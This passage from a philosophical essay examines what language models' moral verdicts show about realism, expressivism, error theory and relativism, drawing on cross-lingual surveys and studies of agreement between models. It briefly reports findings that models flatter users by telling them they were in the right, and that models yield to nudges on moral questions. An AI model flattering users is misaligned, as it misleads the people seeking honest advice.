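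Blackburn once suggested that the second line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying while tolerating getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third has exactly the combination they disapprove of. Crispin Wright objected that on this account they are guilty of a moral failing, when in fact they have contradicted themselves.

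Allan Gibbard's approach comes closer to ordinary logic. Roughly, he treats a moral judgment as ruling out certain plans for how to live. There are four possible plans here:

| Plan | Compatible with line 1? | Compatible with line 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids lying and getting your brother to lie | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids only lying | Yes | No |
| Forbids only getting your brother to lie | No | Yes |
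| Forbids neither | No | Yes |

Only the first plan is compatible with both lines, and it forbids getting your brother to lie, as the conclusion requires. Critics still ask why nobody can coherently forbid and permit the same act. Realists can say that an act cannot be both wrong and not wrong, but expressivists have to explain the conflict in terms of attitudes or plans.

Language models handle arguments like this easily, which might seem to favour inferential-role theories of meaning instead. On these theories, the meaning of a word lies in the inferences people make with it, including what entitles them to use it and what follows when they do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Simonelli's 2026 defence of such a theory, on which a system could understand concepts without feeling anything.

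But the argument about lying is poor evidence that a model understands "wrong", because drawing the conclusion requires only a grasp of "if". Suppose that glimming is dask, and that if glimming is dask, getting your brother to glim is dask. Anyone can see that getting your brother to glim is therefore dask, although "glimming" and "dask" mean nothing.

Knowing which conditionals to accept takes more. "If eating your brother's dinner is wrong, getting your brother to eat it is wrong" has much the same form as the second line but is absurd. A model that accepts one and rejects the other must know something about what makes acts wrong, or at least about what people call wrong. So a model's skill with moral language can involve more than syntax. However, realists and expressivists also expect people to make these inferences and models to learn them, so the skill doesn't show that the inferences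 are all there is to the meaning of moral language.

A model that used "wrong" perfectly but had no attitudes would seem to be a problem for expressivists. They could reply by comparing it to a recorded announcement at a railway station. "We apologise for the delay" is an apology because of how people use those words, even though the loudspeaker feels no regret. Similarly, the model's sentence could express disapproval because of how English speakers use "wrong", even if the model has no attitude of disapproval.

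Lu argues that the usual forms of expressivism fit AI badly, because a system could have moral capacities without emotions or desires. Lu thinks the standard rival view, that moral judgments express beliefs, has a similar problem. But Lu's second condition requires moral intentions, which Lu describes as plan-like commitments to act. These are close to the states that Gibbard thinks moral judgments express, so a system that met Lu's conditions would fit Gibbard's expressivism quite well. Current models may not fit it, because they act on their stated judgments inconsistently.

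### Why error theorists also expect fluent models

Error theorists have little trouble explaining the models' success, because a model can become fluent in false claims, such as those of astrology. But they must also explain why people make so many false moral claims in such an orderly way. One suggestion is that people want others to cooperate, and "you must" sounds more authoritative than "I'd like you to". If that is enough to explain the text models are trained on, error theorists should expect fluent models about as confidently as realists do.

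J. L. Mackie's main argument for error theory was that objective values would be "queer", meaning utterly unlike anything else we know of. They would have to motivate people yet play no part in scientific explanations, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. Language models acquired moral judgment without such a faculty, through the same general training that taught them chemistry. This makes it harder to argue that competent moral judgment requires one. But realists who believe in the faculty can reply that models learned from people who had it.

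Lu doubts that Mackie's argument applies to AI, partly because what counts as natural may differ between species. Lu suggests that hormones and beliefs are natural for humans, while weights and algorithms are natural for an AI. This seems to confuse what an investigator is made of with what it can study, since hormones are part of the natural world whether or not the investigator has any.

Error theorists have less support for their claim that ordinary moral talk is about objective facts, and if that claim is false, there may be no error. Asking models about the nature of morality won't help much. Lu reports that most models describe themselves as pluralists, who believe in several basic values that hold universally, but attributes this to how developers trained them. Studying the human text directly would be more useful, for instance to see whether people treat "it's wrong for you but not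 for me" as a contradiction. That could show what people assume when they make moral claims, but not whether the assumption is true.

If the error theorists are right, a model that condemns Tom is stating a falsehood, which is awkward for developers who want honest models. Fictionalists propose keeping moral talk as a useful fiction. It is correct to say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, although he never existed, and it could similarly be correct to say that Tom acted wrongly. Lu reports that Klincewicz and Frank argue that fictionalism is the least demanding view on which someone could accept a model's advice as moral judgment. But Holmes had a single author, and the moral fiction would have millions who disagree with one another.

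### True relative to whom?

Relativists have to say whose framework makes a model's verdict true. Suppose Tom's circle treats promises between friends lightly, while his friend's sister belongs to a stricter community. Tom and the sister both ask the same model whether Tom acted wrongly.

If the user's framework counts, the model can truthfully tell the sister that he did and Tom that he did not. This makes it hard to say what is wrong with flattery. Lu cites evidence that models asked for advice tend to tell users they were in the right. A relativist can call this a mistake when users have misapplied their own code, but not when that code permits what they did.

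The framework could instead come from the training text, but that text contains many codes, and blending them need not produce another code. Suppose half of them make the eldest child responsible for ageing parents and the other half make all the children share the work. A model that gave each answer half the time wouldn't be following either kind of code. The developer's written principles are more definite, but the sister wasn't asking whether Tom had violated a company's document. The relativist also can't easily appeal to the model's own framework if the model has no settled standpoint.

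Perhaps the best reply is that the model's verdict is incomplete until someone supplies a framework, just as "it's raining" is incomplete until we know where. The full verdict could then be that Tom acted wrongly by the standards of the sister's community. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't help either of them decide whose standards to use.

Lu makes a similar point about future systems that far surpass us. People often become relativists because they realise they would probably share another culture's views if they had grown up in it. Nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligent machine, so we have no such reason to defer to its values. That weakens one motive for relativism, although relativism could still be true.

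Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes testing these views by looking inside models. Waldner expects moral features to stay the same across training runs and model designs if realism is true, and to cluster by culture if relativism is true. These predictions don't clearly separate the two views, because relativists can also expect shared features wherever communities have similar needs, and realists can expect clusters wherever communities make different mistakes. But separate clusters would at least suggest that a model keeps different moral codes apart instead of blending them, and such a model might be able to tell Tom and the sister whose code it was applying.

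## Variation across languages and cultures

J. L. Mackie's other argument for error theory starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society. Mackie accepted that disagreement alone doesn't rule out objective values, because scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. He says that "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not the other way round (quoted in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare). He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive the same objective values, most of them badly.

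The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied a case that fits his account well. They asked why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports that their explanation was a culture of honour that permits harsh responses even to small insults. Many settlers in the South came from herding families in places such as Scotland, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves.

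A realist can accept all of this. Even if herders came to approve of revenge because it protected their cattle, revenge may still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats Mackie's explanation as neutral about whether moral facts exist. The explanation shows at most that we don't need moral facts to explain the variation. A critic needs a further premise to use the variation as evidence against realism, such as David Wiggins's idea that people will agree on a truth in favourable circumstances. If the circumstances are favourable, realism would then predict less disagreement than we find.

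Realists reply that moral disagreements often don't come from different basic principles. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because one of them thinks it deters murderers. A society that accepts polygamy and one that condemns it may be applying the same basic principle under very different conditions. Self-interest also distorts judgment, since people who profit from a practice are slow to see what is wrong with it. And some moral beliefs have very few opponents, for example that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. Mackie thought the reply about shared principles was only partly successful, because people often condemn an act immediately, without deriving the judgment from any principle.

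So the dispute is largely about how much disagreement would survive if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well. Philosophers call such disagreement radical. Some think the culture of honour is an example, while others suspect its members haven't reflected enough. Nobody can settle this by removing the ignorance of two whole societies and checking whether they still disagree.

A language model seems to offer a way around this problem. The same weights produce its answers in Arabic and in Spanish, so it has the same information about the effects of capital punishment in both languages. If its moral verdicts still matched the culture of each language, ignorance of the facts could hardly explain the difference.

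### From the Moral Machine to multilingual surveys

The best-known data on how moral choices vary between countries come from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores for how strongly people in four countries preferred to spare the larger group: 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. The scale gives 0 to the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 to the strongest, so Japan's score doesn't mean that Japanese people are indifferent to how many people are spared. Countries with very different scores can still share the same principle and differ only in how strongly they favor it.

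In a 2022 paper on moral mimicry, Gabriel Simmons told GPT-3-generation models that they were politically liberal or conservative, and the models produced moral reasons typical of that side. Researchers who vary the language or country in a prompt also have to consider that the model may be playing a character.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o mini's answers with responses to two large international surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They used 13 questions about how far something can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question ten times in every survey language, averaged the answers, and weighted the languages by their share of each country's questionnaires. For Canada, English counted for 77 per cent and French for 23.

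The model's answers varied a good deal by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Overall, Western and non-Western countries looked more alike in the model's answers than in the surveys, though the pattern depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Public opinion | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and benefit fraud, fare-dodging, bribes | More lenient than the model in most countries | Near-total condemnation in almost every language |
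| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Varies widely, with Western publics more accepting | Close to Western opinion in all languages |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Varies within both groups of countries | More accepting than many non-Western publics |
| Political violence | Low acceptance everywhere | Widely scattered, often near the middle of the scale |

Vicario and colleagues at one point call the model more restrictive than people outside the West on the second group of subjects. This conflicts with the rest of their account, in which Western publics are more accepting and the model moves everyone else towards them.

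Some of the flattening also comes from the study's method. Argentina, Mexico and ten other places used only Spanish questionnaires, so they get identical scores regardless of what people there think. Spain, where 95 per cent of the questionnaires were in Spanish, gets nearly the same scores, so the method places a Western European country close to Latin America. The study also covers only one small model from 2024, so its pattern may not hold for current systems.

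Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, used dilemmas instead of survey questions. They took 847 from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. They translated each set into the other language and had nine models judge every case in four conditions, with the story and the written reasoning each in English or Chinese. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

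On the Reddit cases, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of people a model blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning language matters about twice as much holds for these averages but not for individual verdicts. Changing the story language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and more for some models. The reversals from changing the story language went in both directions and largely cancelled out, whereas Chinese reasoning tended to make models more lenient.

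The considerations that made a model harsher or more lenient stayed in much the same order across conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues infer that models apply the same priorities less strictly in Chinese rather than adopting a different morality. But they ranked only seven broad considerations, such as care and loyalty, and such a coarse ranking can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

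### Why a model's answers vary

Some variation has no cause worth looking for. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten survey questions, repeating and rewording the instructions. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models.

In 49 of 117 cases, the noise was larger than the differences that researchers usually interpret as cultural. Changing only the tone of the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units on a standard map of the world's values, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad compared models rather than languages, but the same caution applies to a shift of a few points between languages.

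Variation larger than the noise could reflect a cultural difference in the training text. If Chinese writers are more forgiving of strict parents than English writers are, a model that predicts Chinese text should learn to be more forgiving in Chinese. It should then agree with Chinese speakers in Chinese about as closely as with English speakers in English.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, could check this because one of their benchmarks contains judgments that native speakers made in each of six languages. They gave it to 13 openly available models and scored the models' agreement with those judgments on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The moral values of the people who labelled the cases were also weak predictors of the models' choices. How much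 those people cared about harm, for instance, didn't significantly predict the choices in any of the six languages.

Uneven training data explains these scores better than culture does. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions usually scores about 0.5, so a score of 0.32 in Hindi suggests that models often fail at the task in that language, rather than that they learned a different morality from Hindi text. On cases that Chinese annotators labelled, models did best in Russian and better in English than in Chinese, which a cultural explanation would not predict.

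In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found something similar with 26 models and 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the match with local opinion by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even models built for Arabic did worse. Zahraei and colleagues can't say whether the models know less about the culture in those languages or just handle the languages less well.

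Translation can also change the question. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, point out that a dilemma set at Thanksgiving keeps its American setting when translated into Korean or Hindi. They had a model adapt dilemmas for speakers of five other languages, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company, and native speakers then corrected the results. Adapting the dilemmas removes the foreign setting but makes the versions less comparable, because a Korean reader may know things about the Korean company that change the verdict.

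Moral words may not have exact equivalents in other languages. If the usual translation of "wrong" in some language is closer to "shameful", a speaker who says that Tom's broken promise was not shameful hasn't contradicted his friend's sister. This would be a difference in meaning rather than the difference in opinion that Mackie's argument relies on.

Finally, the prompt may suggest a character. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested the effects of language and character separately, using 101 World Values Survey questions across 13 countries. They first asked each question in the local language without mentioning a country. In the other conditions, they told the model which country the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table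 shows how much closer each change brought the answers to local opinion, compared with asking in English. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country given | Answering as a local | Predicting a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
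| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language shifted the answers by 0.10 to 0.14 on the same scale, but almost none of that shift was towards local opinion. Models evidently contain more information about opinion in Jordan or India than their answers reflect when merely prompted in Arabic or Hindi, and they use that information when instructed to.

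Li and colleagues got models to reason in Chinese by telling them that they were native Chinese speakers who thought only in Chinese. This prompt assigns a character as well as a language, which makes the Chinese results harder to interpret. When the researchers asked models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the shift toward leniency became smaller but did not disappear. The models' Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation.

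### Why a model's answers look alike

Uniform answers need explaining too, and English is the obvious suspect. Suppose that in every language a model's answer M mixes local opinion L with English-speaking opinion E, which has a weight w between 0 and 1:

M = wE + (1 − w)L.

The difference between the model's answers for two countries, a and b, is then

M(a) − M(b) = (1 − w)(L(a) − L(b)).

If the weight w is 0.7, a gap of five points between two publics shrinks to 1.5 points in the model. This shrinkage fits the Lucca results on divorce and abortion well. But no such weight can widen a gap, so the mixture can't explain why GPT-4o mini's answers on political violence varied more than people's did. It also doesn't easily explain the results on tax fraud and bribery, where the model was stricter than most publics.

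Post-training is a more likely reason for that strictness, because developers don't want an assistant that condones fraud. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) suggests that post-training may shape models' values more generally, because developers are unlikely to have manipulated web data much in favour of their own values. However, English dominates the web without any manipulation, so pretraining could also favour the values of English speakers.

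The effects of post-training also differ between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions in situations where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's preference. Post-training made Llama more likely to allow the preference, and made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Post-training may sometimes only hide what a model has learned. When models declined to answer a sensitive question, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models had assigned to the possible answers. These were slightly closer to local opinion than the answers models gave freely, though the two came from different sets of questions.

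The developer's country seems to affect a model's values less than one might expect. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map of values, including four from Chinese companies, fell in the self-expression half, where researchers had previously found OpenAI's models. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite, that GPT-4 resembles Americans and the Chinese model ERNIE Bot resembles Chinese people, and attributes this to their training text. Two models are too few to support that explanation, since they also differ in their developers and post-training. Researchers could separate the causes by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions in many languages. If the base model's answers were already similar across languages, the similarity would come from pretraining, probably from the amount of English.

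Correcting the bias can create another kind of uniformity. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that training models on answers from the World Values Survey brought them closer to national opinion but made their answers less diverse. For example, a model that always gives the typical Egyptian answer leaves out the views of the many Egyptians who disagree.

In October 2026, philosophers circulated the Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI (quoted at length in Weinberg, 2026). The statement opposes resolving disagreements between languages by "treating the English judgment as authoritative", when only about 6 per cent of people speak English natively. It calls on developers to align models separately in each language, using data on how ordinary speakers of that language use words.

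Their complaint is mainly about meaning, and their proposal makes sense for meaning because Korean speakers' use of a Korean word settles what it means. Moral verdicts are different. Realists can agree that English speakers have no special access to moral truth, but they would say the same of Korean speakers. A developer who aligned a model's verdicts on divorce with local opinion in each language would be acting as though relativism were true. There may be good political reasons to do that, such as respect for users, but any resulting variation in the model's verdicts would reflect the developer's choice and so wouldn't be evidence for relativism.

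### Divorce and political violence

Attitudes toward divorce vary across countries, and Western publics generally find it easier to justify. Suppose researchers asked people in two countries about a specific case in which both partners want to separate, each has an income, and their children have grown up. If most of the difference between the countries disappeared, people had been disagreeing about circumstances, such as whether a divorced woman can support herself. Divorce would then no longer support Mackie's argument from moral disagreement against moral realism.

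If the difference remained among people who knew the same facts, had nothing at stake and had thought hard about the question, it would start to look radical, which would count against realism given Wiggins's premise. It would support relativism in particular only if people also treated the two verdicts as compatible. The evidence would favour realism only if opinion in both countries moved towards the same answer as people learned more, without one country simply imitating the other.

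The similarity of GPT-4o mini's answers about divorce is not evidence of any such movement, because the people who speak those languages still disagree.

Attitudes to political violence vary much less, and people in all the surveyed countries mostly reject it. This agreement alone doesn't favour realism, because Mackie can explain it too. Every settled way of life depends on people not killing their political opponents, so every society has a reason to condemn such killings. Realists would need agreement that ways of life don't explain. For example, members of a faction that would benefit from assassinations and had no fear of reprisals might still condemn them after careful thought. If that happened in many unrelated societies, shared needs would be a less convincing explanation, although a constructivist could still say that these people see what a fair agreement requires.

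The agreement would help relativists only if it were merely verbal. One respondent may picture a riot, another a bomb in a market and a third an uprising against a dictator. Researchers could ask respondents about each case separately. If verdicts then differed according to each country's history, and still differed after discussion, the apparently shared norm would turn out to be several norms under one name. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the model's scattered answers similarly come from different interpretations of how severe the violence is. Its answers could therefore vary even if the norm stayed the same.

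### Models as evidence about people

Given these results, one model answering in two languages can't stand in for two well-informed societies. The model may have the same information in both languages, but it uses one language better than the other, and switching languages mostly doesn't bring its verdicts closer to those of the language's speakers.

A model's answers match local opinion more closely when it is asked to predict that opinion. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for predictions, its average distance from local opinion fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because they compared one answer with a whole population. If 62 per cent of a country says yes and the rest say no, even the best single answer doesn't match the views of 38 per cent of the people. Such disagreement within a country matters for Mackie's argument, which relies on differences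 within societies as well as between them.

The predictions improved most on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and least on trust in institutions and democracy. Outsiders also have firm stereotypes about religion and gender roles. A model could predict Jordanian opinion fairly well from what foreigners write about Jordan, or from published results of the survey itself. In the second case, the model would add nothing about Jordanians that isn't already in the survey.

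Researchers can still use a model's predictions to decide what to investigate, especially when the predictions differ from survey results and someone can check which is right. No such check is possible for communities that have written little and that nobody has surveyed, although a substitute for surveys would be most useful there.

Models could do more to help design the studies philosophers need. A model can quickly write fifty versions of the divorce case, varying the couple's income, the law, the age of the children and what the neighbours will say, and native speakers can correct the wording in each language. People in each country would then judge the cases. If they came to agree once the circumstances matched, realists would have better evidence for their first reply to Mackie than any model's answers could provide.

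## Agreement between models as an argument for realism

Many realists accept some form of the convergence hypothesis, the claim that capable, well-informed reasoners with different starting points would come to agree on moral questions. They would welcome it if, for example, people in two countries came to agree about divorce once they judged the same cases with the same facts. Language models built by rival companies already agree on many moral questions. If each model had worked out its answers independently, their agreement would be some evidence that there are correct answers to find.

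### Convergence and moral truth

Michael Smith gives convergence its largest role. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. Being fully rational includes knowing the relevant facts and having coherent desires. He thinks there are moral facts only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, error theorists would be right. Smith calls himself a realist, but by the robust definition his view is closer to constructivism, because it grounds moral truth in what rational people would want.

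Peter Railton, a naturalist, expects convergence over the course of history. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he suggests that an act is right, roughly, if it is rational from a standpoint that counts everyone's interests equally. A society that ignores the interests of a large group tends to suffer unrest, which puts pressure on it to take that group into account. Railton therefore expects moral norms to cover more people over time, though with many setbacks.

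Derek Parfit was a non-naturalist, so he couldn't appeal to moral facts that cause unrest. In *On What Matters* (2011), he says we recognise moral truths by thinking about them, much as we recognise mathematical ones. He admits this would be hard to believe if people who knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences still disagreed deeply. He predicts that such people would mostly agree, and he spends much of the book arguing that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles.

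However, reasoners could converge even if realism were false. Nearly all people like sweet things, but cats can't taste sweetness, so human agreement about sugar reflects how human taste works. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that an AI system might come to share our values either by discovering objective values or by adopting the ones that evolved in humans. Both would produce the same agreement. Korsgaard, a constructivist, also expects rational agents to converge.

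Realism could also be true without convergence. There is a fact about how many words Socrates spoke on the day he died, but historians will never agree on the number, however clever they become. Some moral truths may be equally out of reach. People might also find the truth and not care about it. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) considers whether the correct moral view might be too alien to motivate anyone. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill asks how far future moral convergence will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational". A society could achieve any one of these without the others.

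*Against Coercion* predicts that, if moral facts are objective, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with them whatever its designers want. Realism alone does not support this prediction, which also requires that the AI can discover those facts and that they motivate it to act. Convergence is therefore at most evidence for realism.

### How far the models agree

*The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (2025) introduces PRIME, a method that combines direct questions with established dilemmas. All six models in the study prioritized care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such a ranking may come from safety training, from the large amount of argument from universal principles in public writing, or from both.

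The agreement looks weaker when researchers measure how wrong models judge each act to be, instead of how they rank the acts. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order as a nationally representative sample of Americans, but each developer's models tended to have a recognisable profile. For instance, OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. Only Meta's and xAI's judged breaches of mere social convention at least as severely as people did.

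For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Their answers gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. A realist could say that better-informed reasoners make fewer of the common mistakes. But American liberals differ from conservatives in much the same way, so only someone who already sides with the liberals would call the difference an improvement. Kirgis can't tell which stage of training caused the difference, but suggests that training models directly for honesty may contribute, because disloyalty often involves honesty.

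Machidon and colleagues found that three frontier models agreed with one another on the verdict 91 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators did. The models' reasons were much more alike than people's. The average overlap in the principles they cited was 0.69 on the commonsense items and 0.48 on the deontology items, compared with 0.42 and 0.27 among people. We might expect similar reasons if the models had found the moral truth separately, but we would also expect them if the models had all learned to explain themselves from similar examples.

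The models agree mainly on easy cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models from different companies. Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and agreement on the other 21 was only 0.08. That figure is low partly because Madur grouped those scenarios together because the models disagreed on them, but many are also cases that philosophers dispute.

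Supporters of the convergence hypothesis should expect models to agree more when they think for longer. When Madur turned on the models' reasoning modes, agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23. However, scenarios chosen for unusual disagreement tend to show less of it when retested, even without reasoning. The overall agreement score barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.79. If the models had stayed unanimous on the other 79 scenarios, it would have risen to about 0.84, so reasoning must have created nearly as much disagreement on those scenarios as it removed from the disputed ones.

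*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a trend that looks more like convergence. When models were asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, the more capable ones had more similar preferences. The study attributes this mainly to overlapping pretraining data. It also gives a reason not to assume that the models are converging on anything good, since GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

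### What models say about metaethics

One could also ask the models directly whether there are moral facts. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an informal experiment in which models answered questions from a well-known survey of philosophers. Four of the models answered as follows.

| Model | Are there moral facts? | Preferred moral theory | Push the man off the footbridge? |
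|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes (moral realism) | Deontology | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes (moral realism) | Virtue ethics | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes (moral realism) | Virtue ethics | No |
| Gemini 1.5 | Yes (moral realism) | Consequentialism and deontology combined | No |

These answers are weak evidence for moral realism. The prompt included the words "if you had opinions", which invites a plausible guess about what somebody might think. Moral realism is a safe guess, because about 62 per cent of the philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards it. Developers can also change such answers in post-training, as they can change a model's answers about immigration.

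The models' other answers also fit poorly with what we know about them. All four accepted motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate by themselves. If that view is right, models that call an act harmful and then do it without reluctance may not be making moral judgments, and we would have even less reason to consult them about moral facts.

Even a sincere and thoughtful model would be only one more participant in the debate. Its training data includes the same arguments philosophers have read, so its opinion would matter mainly if it came with a new argument, which people could assess for themselves.

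### How many witnesses?

The models' agreement is strong evidence only if they are more like twenty witnesses who each saw a robbery than twenty people who read the same newspaper report about it. Twenty witnesses are much better evidence than one because each saw the robbery, whereas the readers all rely on a single report.

Statisticians have a formula for the difference. Suppose n measurements each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

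σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of n independent measurements would have variance σ²/n. The correlated measurements are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 models and an assumed correlation of 0.8, this gives 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. More models would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25.

We can see what this means for a single verdict by supposing that the models all copy one source on 80 per cent of questions and judge independently on the rest. That gives their errors a correlation of 0.8. Let the source, and each model when it judges independently, be right 80 per cent of the time. If Tom's act was wrong, the probability that all 20 models say so is

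0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.642.

If his act was not wrong, the probability that they all mistakenly say it was is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2²⁰ ≈ 0.160.

Their unanimous verdict is therefore about 4.01 times as likely if Tom acted wrongly as if he didn't. For one model alone, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the other 19 models add almost no evidence. If all 20 had judged independently, the ratio would have been 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

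Researchers have measured how strongly models' errors correlate on questions with an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

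Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that this happened 87 per cent of the time on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

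Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. This weakens any argument that relies on agreement growing with capability, because the growing agreement could come from shared errors as well as from models getting closer to the truth. Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the answer key, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out about errors that GPT and Claude models have in common, but this seems unlikely to explain most of them.

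There are several obvious reasons for models to make the same moral mistakes:

- Developers train on much the same web pages, books and papers. If most of those sources share a prejudice, most models will learn it.
- Many models learn from other models' outputs. Developers use a stronger model's answers as training examples, and they also collect web pages that a model wrote.
- Companies have similar goals in post-training. They all want an assistant that avoids harm, treats users fairly and doesn't embarrass them, which by itself could explain why care and fairness come first.
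- Some models share a developer or a basic design, and Kim and colleagues found that both make errors more alike.

Nobody can calculate ρ for moral questions, because that would require knowing which verdicts are errors, so the 0.8 above is an assumption. Kohli's 0.39 may be a better guess, but even then 20 models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

If 20 models condemn Tom, random errors in learning from human writing are a poor explanation for their agreement, so we can be more confident that human writing condemns people like him. But even models that reproduced that writing perfectly would be only as reliable as the writing itself, however many of them agreed.

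The convergence hypothesis is also about reasoners with different starting points, but current models start from nearly the same place. Researchers could train some models to be consequentialists and others to be deontologists, as Del Pinal and colleagues did, and then let them argue. If the models came to agree, that would be better evidence for the hypothesis than there is now.

However, the models would have to change their answers because of good arguments. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compares how readily nine models change their answers when nudged towards the benchmark's answer and away from it, using a ratio that equals 1 when the direction makes no difference. The ratio was 1.58 for factual questions but only 1.04 for moral ones. On questions where at least seven of the nine models had initially agreed, the contrast was larger, at 1.77 for factual questions and 0.94 for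 moral ones. So even where models agree about morality, nudging them away from the benchmark's answer works about as well as nudging them towards it. A debate between such models might end in agreement only because one side was more insistent.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Shared text would matter less if models trained on quite different kinds of data still ended up alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the objects outside. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and Huh and colleagues think that a network that learns enough from either will represent that world.

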